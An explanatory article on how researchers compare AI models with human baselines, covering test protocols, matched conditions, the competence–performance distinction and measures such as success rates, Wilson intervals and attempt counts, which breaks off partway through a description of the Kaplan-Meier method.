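# Human baselines in AI evaluation: comparing models with published human data on success rates and attempts

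## What a human baseline is and what it is compared with

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, which researchers compare with an AI model's score on the same task. If adults solve 80 of 100 puzzles on average and a model solves 60, the baseline is 80. Most of these comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule. The models are usually large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and reply to prompts. Increasingly, they are agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act step by step in a game, a web browser or a computer.

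A model's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A score of 10% on a new test would be strong if specialists got 5% and weak if schoolchildren got 95%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for outside evaluators, also uses a 10% score to explain what human baselines are for, and adds that the baselines should be statistically robust. Comparing models with each other gives a ranking, which is of limited use to someone who wants to know whether any of them is good. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) lists users and policymakers among the people who need human baselines.

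Guessing how people would do is a poor substitute for testing them. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morals and social situations. On average, their answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time. A model that scored 70% on those questions would agree with the answer key about as often as people did, though its score would look mediocre without that comparison.

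### The parts of a test

A test's protocol is the full set of conditions under which it is given and scored. For a driving test, these include the route, the car, the examiner's script, the list of faults and the pass mark. Task constraints are the limits within which the candidate must work, such as forty minutes on the road and no help from a passenger. In an AI test, they may include a limit on time, tries or moves, or a ban on certain tools.

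An attempt is one complete try at a problem, ending in success or failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this a "trial" and recommends several per task because a model's output varies from run to run. An action is one move within an attempt that changes the state of the task. Thinking does not count, so a chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a bishop has taken one action. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, likewise does not count a model's reasoning as an action.

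The success rate is the share of people or model runs that solve a problem within the stated limits. If 48 of 100 learners pass their first driving test, the success rate is 48%. Attempts to solution is the number of attempts up to and including the first success, so a learner who fails twice and then passes has a value of three. A learner who fails twice and gives up has no value, which makes it hard to calculate an average.

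Unlike a person, a model needs a harness, which is the software that shows it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember or use. A poor harness can lower a capable model's score, so Anthropic treats an agent's score as a measurement of the model and the harness together. In one *ARC-AGI-3* game, the same model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare crediting a model for its harness's contribution to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

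A first-run condition requires that the person or model has not seen the problem before. Someone who solves the same crossword twice, for example, relies mostly on memory the second time. Organisers can meet this condition for people by writing new puzzles and showing each person each puzzle only once. Models may fail to meet it because of contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, points out that outsiders can hardly check for contamination when the developer keeps the model closed.

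### Where the human numbers come from

Many comparisons use published human data, which an earlier study or competition collected for its own purposes. The data are free and immediately available, and the sample may be larger than an AI laboratory would pay for. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the example of public hacking contests, in which players search for a hidden string of text. The players' results in effect provide a human baseline. But players also post their solutions online, where models can learn them.

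The other drawback is that nobody can change the protocol afterwards. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, reused records of people learning video games in a brain scanner. Those people moved on after 60 seconds on each level, whatever the result, whereas the models had to win twice in a row to advance. The researchers cut the human records to fit the models' rule, which is a reasonable fix, but the people had made their choices under the original rule.

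A new human study, run alongside the model test, avoids this. The researchers can give both sides the same problems and interface, and record any differences that remain. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) took this approach with 21 to 30 college students per game. Such studies take money and time, which limits their sample sizes. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build business software agents, two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They also had an AI coding assistant, so the human baseline describes people working with AI. Two people can show that a task is feasible, but not how a larger group would perform.

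Sometimes no human performance has been measured on a task, and experts estimate it instead. UK AISI compared a model's progress through a simulated attack on a company network with the 14 hours it estimated a human expert would need. The best run completed 22 of 32 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours. An estimate takes little effort, and it may be the only reference available for very long or dangerous tasks. But it doesn't show how often people fail or how much they differ, and its error is unknown. Strictly, it is not a baseline in the sense above. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who rely on expert judgment to describe how they obtained it. If people did take the test, the standard asks how many there were, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and whether their test differed in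 any important way from the AI's.

Even measured "human" baselines differ widely in whom they measure and how they summarize the scores. *VISTA* (2026), a harness for visual reasoning, reports results on several benchmarks with human references. One reference is the score of the less experienced of two computer science graduate students, another is the median among 106 people recruited online, and a third comes from 16 adults with university degrees. *Learn2Play Bench* uses the top one, three and five players of each game, from a pool of a couple of dozen. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, does not give full marks to any benchmark that reports a human score without explaining how its makers obtained it.

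### Three claims that a comparison may support

"The model matches humans" is a sentence with at least three meanings, and they need progressively more evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model does as well as people on this task. To support it, a researcher needs two scores, a description of both protocols, and enough people and model runs to rule out luck. Many published claims lack even this evidence. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman performance on tests of language understanding lacked adequate grounding.

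A bolder claim is that the model has the same ability the task was supposed to test, such as reasoning about everyday situations. One test is not enough to show this, because a model may be able to pass it without the ability. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what "it" refers to in sentences like one about a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase because it is too large. By 2020, language models were over 90% correct. Ivanova recounts that researchers then removed the part of each sentence that determines the answer, and models still did better than chance because they were partly relying on word associations. She recommends varied tests, since good results on 20 reasoning tasks with different content and formats are much better evidence than a good result on one. A bad score can also mislead, because it may reflect the test conditions rather than a lack of ability.

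The most demanding claim is that the model solves the task in the same way as people. Scores alone provide almost no evidence for this. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, taught a neural network to tell closed outlines from open ones. The network scored 99.95%, and people scored about 88% on the same kind of image. When the researchers changed the width of the lines, which they expected would not trouble people, the network's score fell almost to chance. Evidence about method has to come from altered problems like these, the pattern of errors, hesitation and response times, or the model's internal workings.

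Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it equals people's accuracy and "human-like" if it also shares their errors and uncertainties. A model can make very human mistakes and score below people, or score above them by a method no person would use. Human-like behaviour can also come from internal processes quite different from people's. Burnell and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of method and measure only what a system can accomplish. That seems right for many practical purposes, provided nobody later cites the result as evidence about how the system thinks.

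### One puzzle, two sessions

In a hypothetical study, a research group asks a volunteer to solve a sliding puzzle on a screen. Eight cars stand on a six-by-six grid, each can move only forwards or backwards, and the player must clear a path for the red one to leave through a gap in the edge. The volunteer signs a consent form, reads three sentences of instructions and plays an easy practice board before the real one. She drags the cars with a mouse. After four minutes she is stuck and presses the reset button. Seven minutes after starting, she gets the red car out, having made 31 moves since the reset.

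The group then gives the board to a model. The harness turns the picture into six lines of letters, adds the rules and a required reply format, and sends it all as text. The model replies with a move, and the harness updates the grid and sends it back, until the red car is out or the model has used 60 moves. The group runs this 20 times. The model gets the car out in 12 of the runs, typically in 40 seconds and 50 moves.

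| | The volunteer | The model run |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Three sentences, which she may skim | Full rules and a reply format, resent every turn |
| Practice | One easy board, and a lifetime of moving objects | No practice board, but perhaps similar puzzles in training |
| Sight of the screen | A coloured picture | Rows of letters |
| Input | Mouse, with slips | Typed moves, with formatting errors |
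| Memory | Her own, including the failed first go | Whatever the harness keeps, wiped between runs |
| Time | Ten minutes, with a visible clock | No clock, but a cap of 60 moves |
| Feedback | A blocked car visibly stays put | An error message, if the harness sends one |
| Tools | None | None here, though a harness could allow code |
| Payment | An hourly fee and a bonus per solved board | None |
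| Permission to quit | At any moment | Runs until success or the cap |

Some seemingly minor differences matter, such as whether a task is presented as an image or as text. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of psychology experiments that agents complete in a web browser, discusses the Stroop task, in which people see the word RED in blue ink and must respond to the ink rather than the word. Written out as a sentence, the task is an exercise in following instructions, but on a screen with a two-second deadline it also requires vision, attention and the ability to hold back a response. When the researchers removed the screenshots from four CogArena tasks and gave agents only the page's text, scores fell by 31% to 53%. Text can also be the easier format because, as Burnell and colleagues note, today's models take it in directly, while human readers must pick letters out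 of an image.

Experience is harder to equalise than practice. The volunteer has been parking cars and rearranging cupboards for years, and Funke and colleagues list such lifelong experience among the things a machine usually lacks. Today's language models have a counterpart to it, because they have been trained on more text about sliding puzzles than she will ever read.

A second attempt is different when someone remembers the first. She came back to the board knowing which opening had failed. The model started its second run with no memory of its first, so its 20 runs are more like 20 beginners trying once each than one person trying 20 times. Her number of attempts is also unclear, because her reset could separate a failed attempt from a successful one or be a pause within a single attempt, which is how *ARC-AGI-3* treats resets.

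Feedback between attempts can vary just as much. In *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on changing versions of websites, people retried tasks without being told whether their earlier answer was correct. Without that feedback, a person may abandon a correct answer or repeat a wrong one.

Payment and the right to leave have no real equivalent for models. *M3-BENCH* (2026), on games that mix cooperation and competition, describes a human session with a consent page, hourly pay, encouragement to take short breaks, and freedom to stop at any time. *Learn2Play Bench* added rewards for the highest scores. If a bored volunteer leaves after four minutes, the puzzle is recorded as unsolved, and there is no way to know whether she would have solved it with another minute. A model can output that a puzzle is impossible, but it doesn't quit because it has somewhere else to be.

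Whether the volunteer and the model did the same task depends on what counts as the task. They had the same board and legal moves, but the model never tried to get the red car out of a picture with a mouse within ten minutes. The model was faster and the volunteer used fewer moves, so it is also unclear which did better. Their reliability can't be compared because she played once and the model played 20 times.

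Ivanova's rule is to recreate the same testing conditions by default, and to justify and highlight every departure. For this puzzle, the group could fairly easily give people and the model the same instructions, practice board and cap on moves. It could also send the model the picture. Depending on which comparison it wanted, it could let the model keep notes from one run to the next or bring in 20 volunteers for one attempt each.

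## Why conditions must be matched, and experiments that show it

In the sliding-puzzle example, the volunteer looked at a picture and had ten minutes, while the model received rows of letters and had no clock. If one of them does better, the reason may be greater skill or easier conditions. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they compare adults with babies and people with apes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that AI researchers should adopt their solution. In several cases, a reported difference between people and machines shrank or disappeared once someone changed the conditions.

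### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance is what it does when tested, under whatever limits apply. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s, and it explains why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who can't follow a sentence with several nested clauses also knows the grammar, but has run out of working memory, the limited amount of information people can hold in mind while they think. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge.

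Firestone's argument runs roughly like this:

1. A test records performance, and researchers infer competence from it.
2. Performance also depends on limits that have little to do with the competence in question, such as memory, eyesight, speed or the list of permitted answers.
3. People and machines have different limits. An image classifier receives every pixel of a file but must pick from a fixed set of labels. A person sees sharply only at the centre of gaze but can answer in any words.
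4. Two systems with the same competence can therefore get different scores.
5. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about competence has to equalise the limits, or make allowance for them, and see whether the difference is still there.

Babies drop their toys without seeming to care about gravity, which might mean that they don't understand it or that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that needs no hands, in which they showed babies objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Adapting a test to its subject can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

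Firestone describes three kinds of adjustment for comparing people with machines. The first is to give the machine a human limit. Changes to a photo that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier call a cat a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for changes that still fooled them, the altered cats had doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also said "dog". The second is to give people a machine's limit. Classifiers can't answer "none of these", so they have to label even meaningless patterns, and they confidently call some of them, say, a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the classifier's labels too, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance. The third is to give each party a version of the task that suits it. Psychologists who study rewards give children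 stickers, adults money and rats water, because using the same reward for all of them, such as money, would make the study useless.

The opposite error is to infer competence from success. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of a student who cheats. The network that told closed outlines from open ones, but failed when the lines changed width, is a less obvious case. Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels, far too small to follow a whole outline. It still scored close to 90%. The distractor lines in the pictures were all longer than a patch, so a loose end on a shorter line meant that the outline was open. The first network seems to have relied on something else, since the two failed on different altered pictures. But the experiment showed that a network could score highly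 on this test without the ability the test was supposed to measure.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away successes and rarely to excuse failures. The complaint is fair, but researchers have a good reason to be cautious about successes, because people are quick to credit a fluent machine with a mind.

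### Nested grammar and the practice that only people had

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". This sentence has one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") inside another ("keys" and "are"). To choose the right verb forms, a reader has to remember that "keys" is plural while matching "holds" to the singular "man". The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct and incorrect forms of each verb, so guessing would be right half the time.

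Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made very few errors on the inner verb. With them, the models fell below chance for one combination of nouns, plural-singular-plural, preferring the wrong form more often than not. An example is "The keys that the man near the cabinets". On the outer verb, they stayed above chance throughout.

The "Unlike Humans" in the title refers to published human data from an earlier study by Lakretz and other colleagues, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). That study tested Italian speakers on Italian sentences. They also found the inner verb harder, but they performed above chance. The paper therefore compared English-language models with Italian speakers, which is already a mismatch, though perhaps a minor one.

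Lampinen (2023), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, pointed out a bigger mismatch. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received none. Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts as a substitute for that training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test.

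This undermines the claim that people can handle such sentences and language models can't. It doesn't show that models handle them the way people do. The conditions became closer but not equal, because a few written examples differ from a training session with feedback. Researchers could also match the conditions by looking at how people perform before any training.

The particular models are history, but newer work points the same way. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites one study in which models, like people, rejected centre-embedded sentences as ungrammatical, and another, by Hardt (2025), in which models that had seen examples handled them almost perfectly. (A centre-embedded sentence has a clause in its middle. With two, it becomes something like "The boy that the cat the dog scared liked laughed": the dog scared the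 cat, the cat liked the boy, and the boy laughed.)

The study's own design avoids the original problem, because people and models both read a sentence and answer a question about it. It covers seven difficult structures, including garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead the reader to a wrong interpretation before the end. The researchers suspect that garden-path sentences are difficult for models in a different way from the other structures. The others strain working memory, of which models have more than people, while a garden-path sentence forces the reader to abandon an interpretation. Using the same task doesn't necessarily favour the models, either. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and models the same comprehension questions about garden-path sentences, and both had trouble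 with particular structures. They then asked the models to paraphrase the sentences or turn them into pictures, and the results matched, which makes it less likely that the question format caused the errors.

Nested sentences can also produce the opposite error. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) presents a benchmark of 360 centre-embedded sentences in matched pairs. Both sentences in a pair have the same grammar, but one describes plausible events and the other implausible ones. Six models did worse as the nesting deepened from one level to six, and the performance gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened to a median of more than 25 percentage points. Plausibility would not matter to a model that had worked out who did what to whom, so some of the models' right answers on the plausible sentences were probably guesses from meaning.

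### Object recognition and the choice of pictures

Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photos step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped sharply at that point. A typical fragment might be recognisable to 90% of people, and a slightly smaller one to only 20%. The difference between the two rates, 0.7 in this example, is called the recognition gap. It averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision systems that saw the same fragments. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that these systems lacked.

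But those fragments were the ones at which human recognition collapses, and there was no reason to expect a machine's recognition to collapse at the same ones. Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a neural network in place of the human participants. Their program cropped or blurred each picture, kept the version that the network recognised best, and continued until the network's probability for the correct object fell below one half for every smaller version. On these fragments the network's gap was 0.99. The supposed difference between people and machines had disappeared, though they still differed in which fragments were informative to them.

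The human figure is a difference between shares of people, who vary, while the network's is a drop in a single system's confidence, which can easily go from almost 1 to almost 0. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the network's recognition drops more sharply, but the result does refute the claim that machines have no such drop. Funke and colleagues also cite a study that reversed the original test by using fragments chosen by a machine procedure. On those fragments, people had the small gap and the network the larger one. The original reasoning would then imply, absurdly, that people lack processes critical for recognition.

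Another experiment by the same group weakened one of Firestone's examples. He wanted a machine counterpart to Nim the chimpanzee, a difference from humans that remains after every reasonable allowance, and he chose the task of judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues (2018) had trained nine networks on such problems, and all of them stayed at or near chance. People grasp one of the problems after six examples, but the best network failed to learn it from a million. The pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and human limits could hardly explain why people did better, so Firestone thought the difference was probably deep.

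Funke and colleagues took a larger standard network already trained on ordinary photos, trained it further on 28,000 images, and got high accuracy on every problem in the set. With only 1,000 images, it did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones, so people and networks may still learn at different speeds. Even that is uncertain, because the people had a lifetime of visual experience. Firestone's reasoning was sound, but a difference that remains after some conditions are matched may disappear when another is matched.

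### Extra demands that hide an ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied the problem without human participants. They looked at task demands, the challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand because the candidate must also be able to read, whereas using bigger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder. Young children are especially prone to fail because of task demands, and Hu and Frank asked whether less capable models are too.

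They took 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They tested four abilities, each in a more and a less demanding way:

| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Compare the model's probabilities for a list of answers | Have the model write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
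| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Have the model write the answer | It tended to, but not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read off the probability of that word | Ask which word comes next, and read off the probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Telling good grammar from bad | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct | Yes (p = 0.046) |

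For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, many people give the tempting answer that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. On questions like this, the larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer, so they did not generally score higher than the small ones. The gap between the two tests still tended to narrow as models got larger, but the change was not statistically significant.

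In the other three cases the narrowing was significant, so the more demanding test lowered small models' performance more than large models'. One family of models, Pythia, mostly didn't fit the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on the digit patterns and the last words. The less demanding tests revealed the abilities earlier.

The digit patterns have an alternative explanation. A model that lacks the tested ability can still pick the right answer from a list by luck, but will almost never write it by luck, so the gap between the two tests is bound to shrink as models improve. This explanation doesn't apply to the grammar test, where guessing scores 50% either way, or to word prediction, where both methods measure a probability. But the evidence for grammar is weaker, and Hu and Frank used only one wording for each question. The word-prediction result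 seems the most convincing.

When someone claims that "children can do this and the model can't", the whole reason for a small model's failure may be a question format that an adult hardly notices. Today's leading models are far more capable than those in the study, so these particular demands probably matter much less to them. But they face other demands, such as having to play an *ARC-AGI-3* game without a suitable harness.

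### Judging machines by human ways of solving

Millière and Rathkopf argue that such cases reflect a general bias. They call its first form "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability. Besides task demands, they list limits on computation as a reason a capable model may fail. Many current models generate intermediate text before they answer, and the tester can cap its length. The same model may fail a maths problem under a low cap and solve it under a higher one, much as a student may fail in her head and succeed on paper. They also mention that memorised answers can interfere with a general method the network has already learned.

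It is hard to decide whether a task's demands are obstacles or part of the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models match or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then tested models with a shuffled alphabet. The models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. People must also keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

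This reply's success depends on whether keeping one's place in a sequence is part of reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Researchers can settle the first part by removing the demand and checking whether performance improves. The second part requires a definition of the ability, preferably one they wrote down before they saw the scores. Otherwise, people can decide whether a demand counts as part of the ability according to whether they want to defend or criticize the model.

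Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's success because it used a method that people don't use. On this view, a method should be judged by how generally it works. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if the procedure differs from the one taught in schools, whereas a model that relies on an enormous table of memorised sums can't, because it will fail on a sum that isn't in the table. In Ying and colleagues' terms, a non-human method counts against calling a system "human-like", but not against calling it "human-level".

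Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that people find sentences less acceptable with each added level of nesting. The neat explanation for people is that their grammar permits the sentence but their memory gives out. The paper finds no comparable explanation for current models. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the problem by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which requires no separate store of grammatical knowledge. Their definition does require someone to decide which conditions are ideal.

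### An inflated picture of people

Researchers can also misjudge the human side of a comparison. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (Buckner, 2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. In some past studies of apes, children sat on the lap of someone they knew while chimpanzees faced a stranger through Plexiglas. The researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human reasoning doesn't depend on such comforts.

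Buckner applies this to the complaint that neural networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from 160,000 recorded games and over 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner suggests that a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets tens of thousands of examples, rather than the single one that common sense might count. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images per second, which comes to at least 6,000 views of the toy, and the brain replays memories during sleep. His figure is rough, and nobody knows whether a replayed memory should count like a new picture. Nobody has measured the human number, so the comparison can't rest on it.

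The best argument for collecting human baselines comes from a study in which Ying and colleagues gave nine benchmarks to people. On the worst one, which involved judging whether remarks were supportive, people agreed with the answer key 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Buckner also warns those who rely on competence to settle disputes that researchers can define a competence in different ways, and may then mistake a disagreement about what is worth explaining for a disagreement about facts. He is suspicious of words like "real" and "genuine" before "learning" or "intelligence", because critics can define them more strictly whenever a machine passes the previous test.

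### Whether any contest can be completely fair

If people and machines differ in so many ways, perhaps no adjustment is enough. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argue this for games. They list seven respects in which a contest may be unfair:

- **Input:** do both players get the same information in the same form?
- **Output:** can both make the same moves, with the same speed and precision?
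- **Experience:** have both spent as long playing this game and similar ones?
- **Knowledge:** do both have the same opening books and other material that somebody else compiled?
- **Compute:** do both have the same computing power, however one measures that in a brain?
- **Psychology:** do both get tired or frightened?
- **Common sense:** do both know that dragons are usually dangerous and coins usually worth having?

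Only something very close to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human past, would match people in all seven. So no contest between a person and an AI is completely fair, and winning a game can't establish that a system has human-level intelligence.

The first conclusion seems correct, but nobody applies a standard of complete fairness elsewhere. Canaan and colleagues observe that when two people play, differences in knowledge, calculation and nerve count as skill. Hardly any chess match between people has been fair by the seven-part standard, yet we still learn a lot from chess results about who is better at chess. The second conclusion is also correct, mainly because a single game such as Go is a narrow test, even when the match is perfectly fair.

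The argument rules out an unqualified verdict. "AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, with a human assistant placing its stones" is a good comparison. The two players differed in how they output their moves, but a robotic arm wouldn't have made AlphaGo a better Go player. In a fast video game, the same kind of difference could decide the match. Unequal conditions can also strengthen a result if they favoured the loser. Canaan and colleagues don't think results from unequal contests are meaningless either, and note that researchers often follow a breakthrough by removing some of the machine's advantages.

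DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In private matches, AlphaStar beat two professionals while seeing the whole map at once, except for the areas the game hides. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map, as people must, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. One match is weak evidence that the camera caused the loss. Many matches with and without the camera would show how much the wider view helped, without anyone having to equalise the other six conditions.

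### Identical conditions or equally suitable ones

Researchers who agree that conditions should match disagree about what matching means. Funke and colleagues, like Ivanova, want all conditions, instructions and procedures to be as close as possible for people and machines. Firestone argues that identical conditions are sometimes impossible or undesirable, and that it is then better to choose different tasks for different creatures.

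Both sides cite the same experiment. Funke and colleagues present their work on the recognition gap as a case for closer conditions, and Firestone presents it as a case for giving each party its own pictures. Both descriptions are accurate, because using nearly the same procedure for people and the network (shrinking the picture until recognition failed) produced different pictures for each. Lampinen's study similarly gave both parties an introduction to the task, but people got a training session and models got a few lines of text. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to match the materials, the procedure, or the purpose of the procedure.

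Whether to test people and models under identical conditions depends on what someone wants to know. If an employer will give the same written brief to a person or a model, a test with that brief shows which of them does better with it, and the reason matters little. Such a test is also easy to repeat and hard to rig. But it is weak evidence about ability, because the same conditions may suit one of them much better, as a text version of a visual puzzle suits a language model.

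Equally suitable conditions are better for questions about ability because they give each party a fair chance to show it. But someone has to judge what is suitable. If a team spends weeks improving a model's prompt and gives its human participants three sentences of instructions, the conditions suit only the model. Help can also turn into doing the task. A harness that displays a puzzle board legibly helps the model see the puzzle, but one that searches through possible moves solves part of it for the model.

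When the two approaches might give different answers, the most informative design uses both. A researcher could test people and models on the bare task, test them again with an introduction suited to each, and report all four scores. If models trail people in both versions, a lack of instructions probably doesn't explain the gap. If the gap closes in the second version, as it did with nested grammar, the lack of instructions largely explains the first result. Published human data seldom allow this comparison because people took the test under only one set of conditions, and researchers can now change only the model's conditions.

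## What success rates and attempt counts measure

Even when test conditions match well, the choice of measure can determine whether humans or models appear to perform better, mostly because measures treat failures differently.

In an invented example, ten people and ten runs of a model work on the same puzzle. Each person and each run has up to ten attempts and finds out after each one whether it succeeded. Within a run, the model can see its earlier attempts. Eight people solve the puzzle, on attempts 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The other two quit, one after six attempts and one after nine. Six model runs solve it, on attempts 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the other four fail all ten attempts.

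| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Mean attempts among those who solved it | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Mean attempts up to the cap of ten | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The model needs a third as many attempts as people but fails twice as often, so its developer and a critic could each cite a true figure to support their case. The model and people are almost equal on the last measure, which accounts for both speed and failure.

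### Success rates and their margin of error

If eight of ten people solve a task, another ten might include six solvers or ten, because the sample is small. The standard error is the usual measure of this uncertainty. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of people. Here it is 0.13, and a range of about two standard errors on either side of 80% gives a 95% range of 55% to 105%. No rate can exceed 100%, so the formula is a poor choice for small groups and for rates near 0 or 1.

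The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 for a 95% range, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is 49% to 94% for the people and 31% to 83% for the model, so the experiment can't show which of them succeeds more often. With 100 people and 100 runs at the same success rates, the intervals would be 71% to 87% and 50% to 69%, and the difference would be convincing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses the Wilson interval where models succeeded on all 136 groups of questions. The textbook formula would give a margin of error of zero in that case, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 97.3% to 100%.

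A success rate also depends on how many attempts the rules allow. The cumulative solve curve shows the share who have solved the problem within k attempts. In the example, the model leads 60% to 30% after two attempts, both are at 60% after five, and people lead 70% to 60% after six. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) includes such curves for a game of physical puzzles.

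*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured how people's success rates change with the number of attempts allowed. The study tested more than 1,700 people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. On the harder of ARC's two sets of 400 puzzles, the average success rate was 47.8% on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. If a model gets two attempts per puzzle, the appropriate human baseline on this set is 60.2%.

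### Averages that leave out the failures

The average number of attempts to reach a solution usually includes only successful runs, which can make a better model look worse. Suppose an old model succeeds in six of ten runs, taking 1.3 attempts on average. A new model matches it on those six runs and also solves the other four, each on the eighth attempt. The new model does at least as well in every run, but its average is 4.0 attempts.

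*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and tests other triples to discover it. GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of games and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. In the games they solved, GPT-4o took an average of 0.00 turns, because it succeeded only when its opening guess was right, and Gemini took an average of 11.14. If each failure is counted as the full 45 turns, the averages become about 40 for GPT-4o and 20 for Gemini. Both models are old, but leaving out failures can distort the average for any model.

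Human baselines are also often averages over successes. METR, an organisation that measures AI progress by how long tasks take people, calculates those times from successful runs only.

### What to do about people who quit

The two people who quit in the example still provide some information, because we know that one needs more than six attempts and the other more than nine, if they can solve the puzzle at all. This is called censoring, and it is common in medical statistics. In a cancer trial, some patients are alive when the study ends and others stop coming to appointments, so the doctors know only that they survived for at least a certain time. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual method for handling censored data, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which works for any event that either has or hasn't happened, including solving a puzzle.

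The idea is to count people for as long as they keep trying:

1. For each attempt k, count the people who make that attempt (n_k) and those who solve the puzzle on it (d_k).
2. Calculate the share who fail on that attempt, 1 − d_k/n_k.
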